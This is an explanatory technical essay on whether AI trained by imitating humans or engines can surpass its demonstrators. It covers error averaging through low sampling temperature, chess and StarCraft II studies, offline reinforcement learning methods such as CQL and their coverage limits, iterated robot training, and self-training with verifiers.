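Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one of them. With 101 such advisers, it would be right about 98% of the time. If the advisers all make the same mistakes because they learned from the same faulty textbook, the vote is right only 60% of the time, however many there are. Real crowds fall between these two cases. If everyone shares the same wrong belief on a fifth of the questions, no vote can be right more than 80% of the time.

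A network trained on the advisers' answers doesn't take this vote automatically. If two of them say yes and one says no, it learns to say yes with a probability of two-thirds. If it then answers at random with those probabilities, it is right 60% of the time, as the proof requires. To get the majority answer, the user has to lower the *sampling temperature*, $\tau$, a setting that changes how the network picks from the probabilities $p$ it has learned. In the form that language models normally use,

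$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, a probability of two-thirds becomes 80%, and at 0.1 it becomes 99.9%. The network is still trained by behaviour cloning, with no reward, but it now acts more consistently than its demonstrators did. Zhang and colleagues prove that the network outperforms the best demonstrator at a low enough temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable action would do so too.

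They tested this with chess games from a collection of about a billion that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of the games. One network learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those rated up to 1,300, and another from those rated up to 1,500. The networks received the moves and the result, without ratings, rules or a picture of the board. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

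At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of roughly 1,450 to 1,500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points higher than an opponent should score about 93% of the points in a match, so the network trained on players up to 1,000 was much better than any of the players it imitated. The network trained on players up to 1,500 did not surpass the players it imitated.

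Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Over 100 games played by the imitator of 1,000-rated players, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues argue that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move is often a sound one.

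This would also explain why the strongest group's imitator gained nothing. In positions that came up often, the players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player in that way. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on three networks and a measure of variety that leaves out most of the middle of the game. They also warn that a model's ability to cancel errors is not evidence that it can find solutions a human expert could not.

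In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested averaging with a network of facts about fictional people and places. They gave each of 100 simulated writers a random 20% of the facts and filled the rest of each writer's knowledge with random errors. A language model trained on the writers' paragraphs answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. This is close to the best case for averaging because the writers' errors were independent by design, while real writers often repeat the same myths.

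### Combining what different people know

The proof that averaging needs a low temperature to outperform the people imitated assumes that they all act equally often in every situation. But lawyers write more about law, and doctors write more about medicine. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field and the other wrote the rest, an imitator of both would score $0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.5$, or 82%, even at a temperature of 1.

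Abreu and colleagues give the condition that two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$, must meet for this to work:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x$ is how well each demonstrator does on question $x$, and $g$ is the share of the text about $x$ that each wrote. On average, demonstrators who know more about a question must also have written more about it. In the experiment, each simulated writer was right about only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough writers, the model's accuracy was close to perfect.

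Combining the knowledge of many writers probably accounts for much of what makes language models useful. A model that can discuss both cryptography and international law covers more subjects than any one of the people it learned from, although it may know no more about either subject than the specialists. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) sets out a formal model with five ways for an imitator to beat people, the first of which is averaging noisy answers.

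It is harder for an imitator to answer questions that no demonstrator could answer. For example, one writer might know who wrote a novel and another might know where that author was born, but neither knows both facts. Abreu and colleagues tested a model with 1 billion parameters on questions like this. It learned the single facts almost perfectly, along with 80,000 examples of two-step facts that were each known to one writer. On two-step questions that combined facts from different writers, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple word associations. Rephrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%.

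When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its score rose to over 60%. It could then name the author before giving the birthplace, each a fact that at least one writer knew. Combining knowledge therefore seems to depend partly on how much the model can work out before it answers. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out skill discovery, meaning the discovery of abilities that no demonstrator has.

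### Asking for the best

A language model predicts text that fits the kind of writer the prompt suggests. A user who starts every prompt like the work of a leading mathematician can therefore get results close to the best in the training data rather than the average. The gain can be large if most demonstrators are poor and a few are excellent.

An imitator can learn to perform at a requested skill level only if its training data cover a range of skill and include clues to the demonstrators' skill. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess network that follows written instructions about playing style. Instructions to play like a particular person had a small effect in the intended direction for 94 of 99 players. Asking for strong or weak play didn't change the network's strength, because every player described in its training data had a rating of at least 2,200.

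A prompt can also ask for something that requires more skill than anyone has shown, such as a proof by a mathematician from the year 2300. Cohen and Hutter consider a similar case, a story about a superintelligent AI that takes over the world. A human author can't devise a plan that would work in reality, so a model that imitates human authors would produce a plan that works only in the story. The mathematician's proof would likewise be a present-day writer's idea of future mathematics.

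### Copying an engine, and speed

Because chess engines are already superhuman, a network that imitates one can become superhuman without outperforming it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in roughly 530 million positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained networks to predict these estimates from the position alone. To play, a network estimates the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, without looking further ahead.

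The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament against other programs, it was rated 2,299 and the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data was rated 2,711, so the network was clearly weaker than the program it learned from. Its Lichess rating isn't comparable with the tournament ratings, because people and programs form different pools of opponents.

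Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to copy only Stockfish's best move, which is behaviour cloning in the strict sense. These are the results of a tournament between three types of network, with the clone's rating set to zero:

| What the network predicts | Labels from the same games | Same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best move (behaviour cloning) | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
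| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |

Predicting the value of each move gives the network about 30 times as many labels from the same games, which explains part of its lead. The rest probably comes from what the labels contain, since a best-move label doesn't show whether the other moves were nearly as good or would have lost the game. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning would almost catch up if Stockfish supplied a probability for every move. A developer can therefore get more from the same demonstrator by recording its judgements as well as its choices, but the demonstrator's ability still determines the level the system reaches.

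The paper's impact statement says that this kind of training needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to produce a model much better than that source, so it has very limited potential to introduce unknown capabilities rapidly. This makes sense for a single game and a single engine, because no other source cancels the engine's systematic errors. A language model learns from millions of people, so it can gain more by combining what it learns from them.

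The chess networks also show how imitation can save time. The largest took an average of 57 milliseconds per position, while Stockfish took 1,525 in the unusual set-up used for labelling, which gave it 50 milliseconds for every legal move. The network was about 27 times as fast, but its rating was about 400 points lower. Ruoss and colleagues say their networks would still do poorly in computer tournaments that limit computing power, because Stockfish can play well with much less time.

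The essay *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests that computer imitations of people could think much faster than the people they imitate, and could run in very many copies. In one year, 1,000 copies of an imitator as good as a competent researcher, each running at ten times human speed, would do 10,000 person-years of work. The copies would share the same blind spots, though, and would still have to wait a month for the results of a month-long experiment.

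Extra computing time can also improve performance. In the same tournament, DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero was rated 1,777 when its move-choosing network simply played its first choice, and 2,470 when the full program searched through 400 simulated lines of play before each move. AlphaZero learned by online reinforcement learning, but search could strengthen a cloned network too. Search works so well in chess because the program can simulate the consequences of a move exactly, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

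### Predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the idea that imitating humans limits a model to human ability. A language model is trained to predict what a particular person actually wrote next, rather than to write something a person might have written. Predicting the text can take more ability than writing it.

One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. To write the entry "3,599, 59, 61", a person only has to multiply 59 by 61. A model given 3,599 must factorise it to predict the rest, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are very large. Similarly, scientists can run an experiment and write down the result, while the model has to predict it. Writers may also spend hours on a passage that the model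 has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. To predict exactly which mistake someone will make, a model has to understand how that person thinks, perhaps better than the person does. An actress who can convincingly play a bad chess player, down to each blunder, might be a strong player herself. Human-like output therefore doesn't prove that a model's ability is limited to human level. This fits Cohen and Hutter's premise, which concerns what an imitator does rather than what it could do.

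Some replies to Yudkowsky's post separate two claims that it treats as one. The first, which his examples establish, is that better prediction continues to lower the loss beyond human level. The second is that trained models will acquire the abilities needed to predict that well. One critic pointed out that the lowest possible loss is weak evidence about the loss a particular system can reach.

An ability that would improve prediction may still be unlikely to develop in training. Suppose one token in a billion comes from a list of primes, and perfect factorising would lower the loss on that token by 10. The average loss would then fall by 0.00000001, so training would put almost no pressure on the model to learn factorising rather than slightly better guesses at common words. Training also proceeds by small adjustments, each of which has to lower the loss, and a half-learned factorising method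 may predict no better than none. Abilities are much more likely to develop if they help with many kinds of text and help a little even when incomplete.

Ruoss's chess networks test the argument on a task where the loss rewards the relevant ability on every example. To predict Stockfish's evaluations perfectly, a network would have to reproduce the results of a long search in a single pass. After 15.3 billion examples, the largest network had learned a very good approximation but was still rated about 400 points below Stockfish. In tests on smaller networks, adding layers stopped helping at around 16, and the team couldn't tell whether more scale would close the gap.

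In tests by Shlegeris and colleagues, small models beat people at next-token prediction, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that performance on this task isn't limited to human level. But even when a model is more capable than the people who wrote its training text, ordinary sampling still reproduces their mistakes, so the user needs a suitable prompt or further training to bring out the extra ability. Forecasting is an exception, because a correct prediction of an experiment's result is useful in itself.

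*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a later version of the argument. It claims that training an AI to predict humans is enough "in principle" for it to surpass them, and mentions recent AI systems that do new mathematical work. Developers generally train such systems with online reinforcement learning as well, so the systems' results can't show how far prediction alone would go.

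### Would a second round help?

One imitator's outputs can serve as the next one's demonstrations, so any gain that recurred each time would compound. The gain from averaging out mistakes probably wouldn't recur. At a temperature near zero, a chess network makes almost the same move every time in a given position, so its games would contain few independent mistakes for a second network to average out. The imitator trained on 1,500-rated players' games did not outperform them, which also suggests this, although its data came from people. A gain of 450 rating points in the first round could easily be followed by almost no gain in the second.

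Asking an imitator for the best performance in its data can raise its results to the top of the recorded range, but this works only once. If the next round's demonstrations are all at that level, they contain no better performance to ask for.

Combining knowledge has more potential, because there are far more combinations of facts than facts, and each new conclusion can be a premise for another. But errors also compound. Suppose a model gets 60% of its combinations right, as in the written-out version of Abreu's test, and then combines pairs of its own conclusions. Both premises would be right 36% of the time, so at the same 60% success rate, only about 22% of the new conclusions would be correctly drawn from two correct premises. The developer would need to remove the wrong conclusions before each new round, and training a model to imitate only outputs that pass a check already goes beyond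 copying demonstrators.

Some recent imitation methods aim to outperform their demonstrators through new experience. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds exploration by rewarding a policy for reaching unfamiliar situations. According to the paper, the gains depend partly on tasks where seeking novelty also earns a high return. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines imitation of imperfect experts with reinforcement learning. Any compounding in such methods would come from the added experience rather than from the cloning.

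A developer can run more copies of an imitator for as long as it can buy more chips, regardless of the demonstrators' skill. Doubling the number of chips doubles the number of copies but doesn't make each copy more capable. The copies would speed up this growth only if their work paid for more chips or led to better chips or algorithms.

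## How much more can offline reinforcement learning extract from fixed data?

Offline reinforcement learning can produce much better behaviour than cloning when the records are poor but varied. When the records come from experts, its advantage is smaller and less certain. In both cases, the dataset's coverage limits how good the behaviour can get. Developers can raise that limit by letting the trained policy act, recording what happens and training again, but each round makes the method more like online reinforcement learning.

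### Joining parts of different records

Suppose a maze has a starting point A, a junction B and a piece of cheese at C, worth one point. In one record, a mouse walks from A to B and then turns into a dead end. In another, a mouse that started elsewhere passes through B and reaches C. Neither mouse goes from A to C. A clone that starts at A has two recorded choices to copy at B, so it finds the cheese about half the time. If it also takes its starting point into account, it may never find the cheese, because the only mouse that started at A took the dead end.

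An offline learner can find the whole route by *stitching*, which means joining parts of different records. The best-known method, Q-learning, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. This is the total reward to expect if the policy takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Each recorded step leads to an update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

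Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the situation that followed, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. The second mouse's record shows that going from B towards C is worth 1. The first mouse earned nothing by walking from A to B, but the best action at B is worth 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the value of that walk rises towards 0.9. A policy that always picks the action with the highest value then goes from A to B to C.

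The "max" in the formula makes this possible, because it values the first mouse's walk by the best choice available at B rather than the choice that mouse made. An offline learner can therefore outperform every demonstrator, even if none of them completed the task.

### Why untried actions look too good

The same "max" causes the main problem of offline Q-learning. Suppose the junction has a third exit, which leads to a pit and which no mouse ever took. A neural network gives every action a value, so its value for this exit is a guess. If the guess is 1.5, the maximum at B becomes 1.5 and the value of walking from A to B rises to 1.35. The error spreads backwards through the maze, and the finished policy takes the exit that leads to the pit.

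Random errors are enough to cause this, because taking a maximum picks out the most optimistic guess. If ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the network's guesses have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest guess averages about 1.5. An online learner would soon correct the guess by trying the third exit, but offline training spreads the error further the longer it runs.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) deals with this by being pessimistic about actions that are missing from the data. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

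$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

The first average is over recorded situations and the second is over recorded pairs of situation and action. The logarithm acts as a soft maximum over all possible actions, so reducing the penalty lowers high values in general while keeping up the values of recorded actions. If the recorded action at B has a value of 1 and the untried exit a value of 1.5, the part in brackets is 0.97, and it falls to 0.31 if the exit's value drops to 0. The weight $\alpha$ controls how pessimistic the learner is.

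*Implicit Q-learning*, which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids estimating the value of untried actions. It estimates how good a situation is from the better actions recorded there, then trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that did well. Other methods add a cloning term to the training objective to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. All these methods are safer because they stay near the data, but they may miss better actions outside it. For example, a pessimistic learner would probably never take the third exit, even if it were a shortcut to the cheese.

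### What coverage guarantees

Coverage has an exact definition. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the best possible policy spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of the dataset that consists of such steps. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$d^*(s,a) \le C^*\,\mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

If the data come from the best policy, $C^*$ is 1. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on a kind of step that makes up 1% of the data, $C^*$ is at least 10. If the best policy takes an action that is missing from the data, $C^*$ is infinite.

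Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, took this definition from earlier work by Rashidinejad and colleagues and used it to compare the two methods. They considered tasks with a total return of at most 1, such as those with a single point for success. Leaving out logarithmic factors, these are their upper bounds on how far each learner's expected return falls short of the best policy's:

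$$\text{pessimistic offline learner:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

$$\text{clone:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}$$

$|S|$ is the number of different situations, $H$ is the effective length of the task and $N$ is the number of recorded steps. More data shrinks both parts of the offline learner's bound towards zero as long as $C^*$ is finite. The first part of the clone's bound doesn't shrink, because a clone copies its demonstrators' mistakes. In a task of 100 steps, a $C^*$ of only 1.02 makes that part equal 1, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. Real clones often do much better than this worst case.

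The offline learner improves slowly even when it has a theoretical advantage. Once the dataset is large, the square-root term dominates, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. If $C^*$ is ten times as high, the learner needs ten times as much data for the same guarantee.

If the data don't cover the best possible policy, pessimistic methods can still guarantee performance close to that of the best policy the data do cover. That policy may be far worse than the best possible one.

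Good coverage isn't always enough either. Dylan Foster and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks remain hard even when the data cover every policy well and the network can represent the correct values. The amount of data these tasks require grows with the number of possible situations, which is enormous for a robot that sees through a camera.

### When it beats cloning

With data from a perfect expert, no offline method can beat cloning in general. Kumar and colleagues prove that every learner has a shortfall of at least about $|S|H/N$ on some task, and cloning already achieves this bound. Both cloning and offline reinforcement learning then fail mainly in situations the expert never visited, where rewards from elsewhere don't help.

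Offline reinforcement learning can still do better than behaviour cloning on expert data if only a few moments in a task are critical. For example, a robot can reach an object by many paths and still pick it up, but it has to close its gripper precisely. An offline reinforcement learner can use rewards to learn that most approaches are good enough, whereas a clone tries to reproduce the expert's exact approach. This advantage disappears in tasks where any wrong step is fatal, such as walking along a cliff edge.

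Imperfect data can even be more useful than expert data. An expert who never strays from the path provides no examples of how to return to it. Kumar and colleagues show that if noisy data cover the best policy well enough, the offline learner's worst-case shortfall grows with the square root of the task's length, while a clone's grows in proportion to the length. They tested this on simulated robot tasks, using the same amount of data for each method. The tuned version of CQL has settings to prevent over- and underfitting, which the team chose without extra runs in the simulator. These are the success rates:

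| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The noisy data included failed attempts by a scripted program, and CQL used them to reach success rates of 86% to 92%. Such data are easy to produce in a simulator, but failed attempts on a real robot can break things.

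The results were less impressive with human demonstrations, where neither method was clearly better. On four tasks for a simulated hand, tuned CQL scored 78%, 79%, 74% and 0%, while cloning scored 71%, 86%, 73% and 0%. Without careful tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on most of the tasks in the comparison, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about which method to prefer. Offline RL baselines can also lose badly to clones, as they did in NetHack.

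### StarCraft II under three kinds of training

Researchers can compare cloning, offline reinforcement learning and online reinforcement learning on one task, the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, the top rank on the game's public ladder. It started as a clone of human players, then improved through online reinforcement learning by playing against a league of other versions of itself. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) later tested how well a program could learn to play from the human games alone.

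The dataset contained about 1.4 million games by players in the top 22%, or more than 30 years of play. Coverage was still poor, because a player has roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, compared with 18 in Atari. The networks also received each player's skill rating during training and played with the rating set to its maximum, so even the plain clone was already meant to imitate the best players in the data.

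The ratings below use the Elo system, with the game's strongest built-in bot that doesn't cheat set to 1,000:

| Agent | Training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Supervised, all races | Behaviour cloning | 1,171 |
| New clone | Behaviour cloning | 1,380 |
| New clone, fine-tuned | Cloning, then more cloning of top players' wins | 1,485 |
| Offline actor-critic | Cloning, then offline reinforcement learning | 1,548 |
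| MuZero Supervised with search | Cloning plus a learned value estimate, with search during play | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar Supervised, one network per race, fine-tuned | Behaviour cloning | 1,545 |
| AlphaStar Final | The same, then online reinforcement learning | 2,968 |

The best offline agent was rated 198 points above the new clone and 93 above the fine-tuned clone. A 93-point lead gives an expected score of about 63% in a match. Online training raised AlphaStar's rating 1,423 points above that of its own fine-tuned clone, which would have an expected score below 0.1% against the final version.

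The comparison isn't controlled, because AlphaStar used a separate network for each of the game's three playable races, while the new agents had to play all three with one network. AlphaStar's online training also used several orders of magnitude more computing power. However, more computing power might not have helped the offline agents much. The standard clone stopped improving after about 10 billion training observations, and a clone trained on a tenth of the games did almost as well as one trained on all of them. AlphaStar could use more computing power because it kept producing new games against stronger opponents.

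Several attempts to get more out of the human games failed. Offline Q-learning was unstable and won no games against the bot. Mathieu and colleagues did better with actor-critic training, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how well the game is going. This worked when the critic kept estimating the results of human play. When it estimated the results of the new policy instead, as is usual in online methods, the win rate rose at first and then fell.

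They also tried to improve the policy in repeated rounds. They used search to find better moves than the clone's, trained a new network to imitate those moves, and then searched again with the new network. The second search performed worse than both the first search and the new network playing without search. The team suspects that the search picked unfamiliar actions whose value it overestimated. A large gain from one round of offline improvement therefore doesn't mean a second round on the same data would bring any further gain.

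### More data and bigger networks

Until about 2022, larger networks often made offline Q-learning worse. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022), a project Kumar also led, did most to change this. The team trained one network to play 40 Atari games from 400 million recorded steps. Averaged over the middle half of the games by score, the recorded play was at 51% of human level. CQL reached 77.8%, while a *decision transformer*, which imitates recorded play after being given a high target score, reached 30.6%.

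CQL got worse with larger versions of a network design common in reinforcement learning, but it kept improving with larger versions of a design from image recognition, up to about 80 million parameters. Predicting a range of possible returns instead of a single number raised the largest network's median score from 59.5% to 98.9%. Some earlier failures to scale therefore came from engineering choices rather than a limit of offline learning. The team could do only one training run for each main result, so small differences mean little.

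CQL's advantage shrank with better data. When the recorded play averaged 93.5% of human level, CQL scored 114.1% and the decision transformer 111.8%. In both cases, the data came from the training history of an online reinforcement learning agent that had tried many good and bad actions. CQL never played the games during training, but it benefited from that agent's trial and error. Few collections of human behaviour include so many varied mistakes.

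In *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024) used larger networks, with 32 million to 988 million parameters, on 132 simulated and real control tasks. Their offline reinforcement learning method combined copying the data with choosing actions that had a high estimated value, in adjustable proportions. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.828 for pure cloning and 0.920 for offline reinforcement learning. Ten times the compute therefore called for a network about 6.7 times as large for cloning and 8.3 times as large for offline reinforcement learning. The best amount of data grew at almost the same rate for both methods.

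Offline reinforcement learning earned a higher return than behaviour cloning for the same compute, and its lead widened as compute grew. This is the best evidence here that using rewards can make learning from fixed data scale better than cloning. But the study covers only a hundredfold range of compute, and its curves are fitted to smoothed estimates of return because training loss didn't reliably predict performance.

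Data quality again greatly affected how much offline reinforcement learning improved on behaviour cloning. On one simulated stacking task, where only 28% of recorded attempts had succeeded, offline reinforcement learning reached 55% success, while cloning reached 11%, or 17% when trained only on successful attempts. On 30 pyramid-building tasks where 75% of recorded attempts had succeeded, all the methods scored between 62% and 65%.

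### Why long tasks are harder

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) found that data with good coverage was not enough to solve four long simulated tasks, even when the dataset grew from 1 million to 1 billion steps. The tasks were moving eight cubes into place, solving two versions of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The team removed other difficulties by giving the learner exact positions instead of camera images, and confirmed that the same kind of data was sufficient for versions of the tasks with fewer objects.

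Three standard offline reinforcement learning methods and one form of cloning failed to solve the full set of tasks. In several cases, success rates levelled off far below 100%, and none of the methods could do the eight-cube task. A network about 35 times as large, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, improved performance on some tasks but didn't solve them.

The team blames the *horizon*, the number of steps between an action and its eventual result. Each Q-learning update relies on an estimate from one step later, so errors build up over many steps. To isolate this effect, the team simulated a combination lock that needs between 256 and 4,096 correct choices in a row and returns to the start after any mistake. The data covered every choice evenly, so poor coverage can't explain why standard Q-learning did worse as the lock grew longer. Its value estimates closely matched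 its training targets but were far from the true values.

One remedy is to look further ahead in each update, adding up the recorded rewards over $n$ steps before relying on another estimate:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

On a lock with 4,096 steps, looking 64 steps ahead cuts the number of chained estimates from 4,096 to 64. In the experiment, this made the value estimates much more accurate and improved play, while larger networks and slower training helped little.

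Another remedy is to split the policy in two, with one part picking an intermediate goal and the other working out how to reach it. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in a method called SHARSA. It clones the recorded behaviour, uses a value estimate to choose between several possible intermediate goals, and lets the cloned policy choose the movements. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. Neither mastered all four, even with a billion steps of data, and more data didn't always improve their results.

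Looking further ahead can make a learner miss better routes. If it treats the first mouse's whole walk through the maze, including the dead end, as a single block, it misses the chance to turn towards C at B. It can join blocks together but can't correct mistakes inside them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can make the best policy impossible to identify, and describes three ways this can happen. A developer has to balance the errors that build up over many short steps against the information lost in longer ones.

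### Fresh answers for language models

Direct preference optimisation normally trains a language model on a fixed set of answer pairs, but a developer can also have the model write new answers as it improves. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the choice as a matter of degree. One copy of the model writes answers and a second copy trains on them. Every $s$ training steps, the first copy receives the second's latest parameters. Training is fully online when $s$ is 1, offline when the first copy is never updated, and semi-online in between.

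In tests on mathematics problems and instruction following, semi-online training did about as well as fully online training, and both did much better than offline training. Recent answers therefore improve training, but they don't need to come from the latest version of the model, so developers can produce them in large batches instead of pausing after every update.

The reasons for the gap are less clear. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) had already found an advantage for online methods. It tested whether poor coverage or low-quality answers in the offline data could explain the advantage, and neither did so convincingly by itself. Offline training made models better at telling which of two answers people would prefer but worse at writing good answers, while online training had the opposite effect. A model can apparently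 learn to rank other models' answers without learning to write better ones itself, which would limit what a developer can gain by buying more preference data.

### Robots that practise between rounds

Robot developers can also alternate between training and collection. Springenberg and colleagues began with a real robot arm that had to stack objects. From the original data, which included 330,000 attempts at these tasks, a clone reached only 7.1% success and offline reinforcement learning 69.8%. The team then let the trained policy work, added its attempts to the dataset, trained it further and repeated the process:

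| Stage | New attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | – | 69.8% |
| Round 1 | 110,000 | 84.7% |
| Round 2 | 75,000 | 89.8% |
| Round 3 | 11,000 | 93.2% |

The failure rate fell from about 30% to 7%. The first round halved it, and each of the next two cut it by about a third. Each round had new results to learn from, unlike the failed second search in StarCraft II. If the policy had overestimated an action, it took that action and failed, and the next round could learn from the recorded failure.

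The company Physical Intelligence uses a similar loop for longer household and factory tasks. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model that first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until a task succeeds. Comparing its predictions before and after a movement shows whether the movement helped. If it predicts 40 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 25, the robot has made fifteen steps' worth of progress in ten steps, a gain of five.

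The developers use these comparisons to label movements as positive or negative. The policy learns by ordinary imitation to predict all the recorded movements, with the label as an extra input. When the policy is deployed, it always receives the positive label. It can therefore learn from failed attempts without the unstable Q-learning updates that caused problems in StarCraft II.

After this first stage, the robots practise a particular task. People judge whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. The developers add all the attempts to the dataset, update the network that predicts progress and retrain the policy from its original pre-trained version. They report that this more than doubled successful attempts per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry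 in a new home for over two hours without interruption. People also corrected some attempts, so the gain doesn't come from the reward signal alone.

Amin and colleagues call their method "iterated offline RL". Each round is offline because the dataset stays fixed while the policy trains. Over several rounds, however, the policy affects what data it learns from next, as in online reinforcement learning. The remaining difference is how often the developer updates the policy. If the developer updated it after every few attempts instead of every few thousand, the method would effectively be online reinforcement learning.

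Repeated collection therefore removes the limit of a fixed dataset but makes progress depend on how quickly the policy can gather experience. If every attempt at the espresso task took the full 200 seconds allowed, one robot would need 23 days of continuous work to make 10,000 attempts, while a hundred robots could finish in under six hours. A similar loop could run much faster for a language model whose answers a program can check, because software can make attempts more quickly than robots.

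## Can a model improve by imitating its own best outputs?

A model can improve by imitating its own outputs if something removes the bad ones first. In the board game Go, a network that learned from its own improved play went from random moves to superhuman strength in about three days. Language models have usually made most of their gains in the first two or three rounds of this training. How far a model can improve this way depends mainly on how reliably its outputs can be checked and on whether it keeps getting new, harder problems.

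### The loop, step by step

Self-training needs a model, a set of problems and a verifier. Suppose a developer has 1,000 maths problems with known answers. The model writes 100 solutions to each, with enough randomness that they differ. The verifier, a program, compares each solution's final answer with the known one. The developer keeps the solutions whose answers match, trains the model to imitate them with the ordinary cloning loss, and repeats the process with the improved model.

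Zelikman and colleagues popularized this method for language models in 2022 with STaR, which keeps the model's written reasoning whenever it leads to the right answer. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR and two successors from 2023, ReST and ReST-EM, as examples of the method, which is also called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*.

The number of attempts determines which problems the model can learn from. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

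$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. That chance falls to 1% for a problem it solves 0.01% of the time, and the developer would need 10,000 attempts to raise it to 63%. The coverage limit of offline learning therefore applies here too, although the model now produces its own dataset.

The limit can move from round to round. If imitating solutions to the easier problem raises the success rate on the harder one from 0.01% to 1%, the next 100 attempts will probably include a solution to it. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses this feedback, in which a better model produces more outputs that pass the verifier, and these provide more training data for the next round. It also explains why improvement eventually levels off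 and gives conditions under which moving from easy tasks to hard ones works better than training on a fixed mixture.

### Imitating successes is reinforcement learning

Self-training looks like behaviour cloning, because each update makes recorded text more probable. But the verifier supplies a reward. The basic online reinforcement learning method, REINFORCE, changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases the expected reward:

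$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

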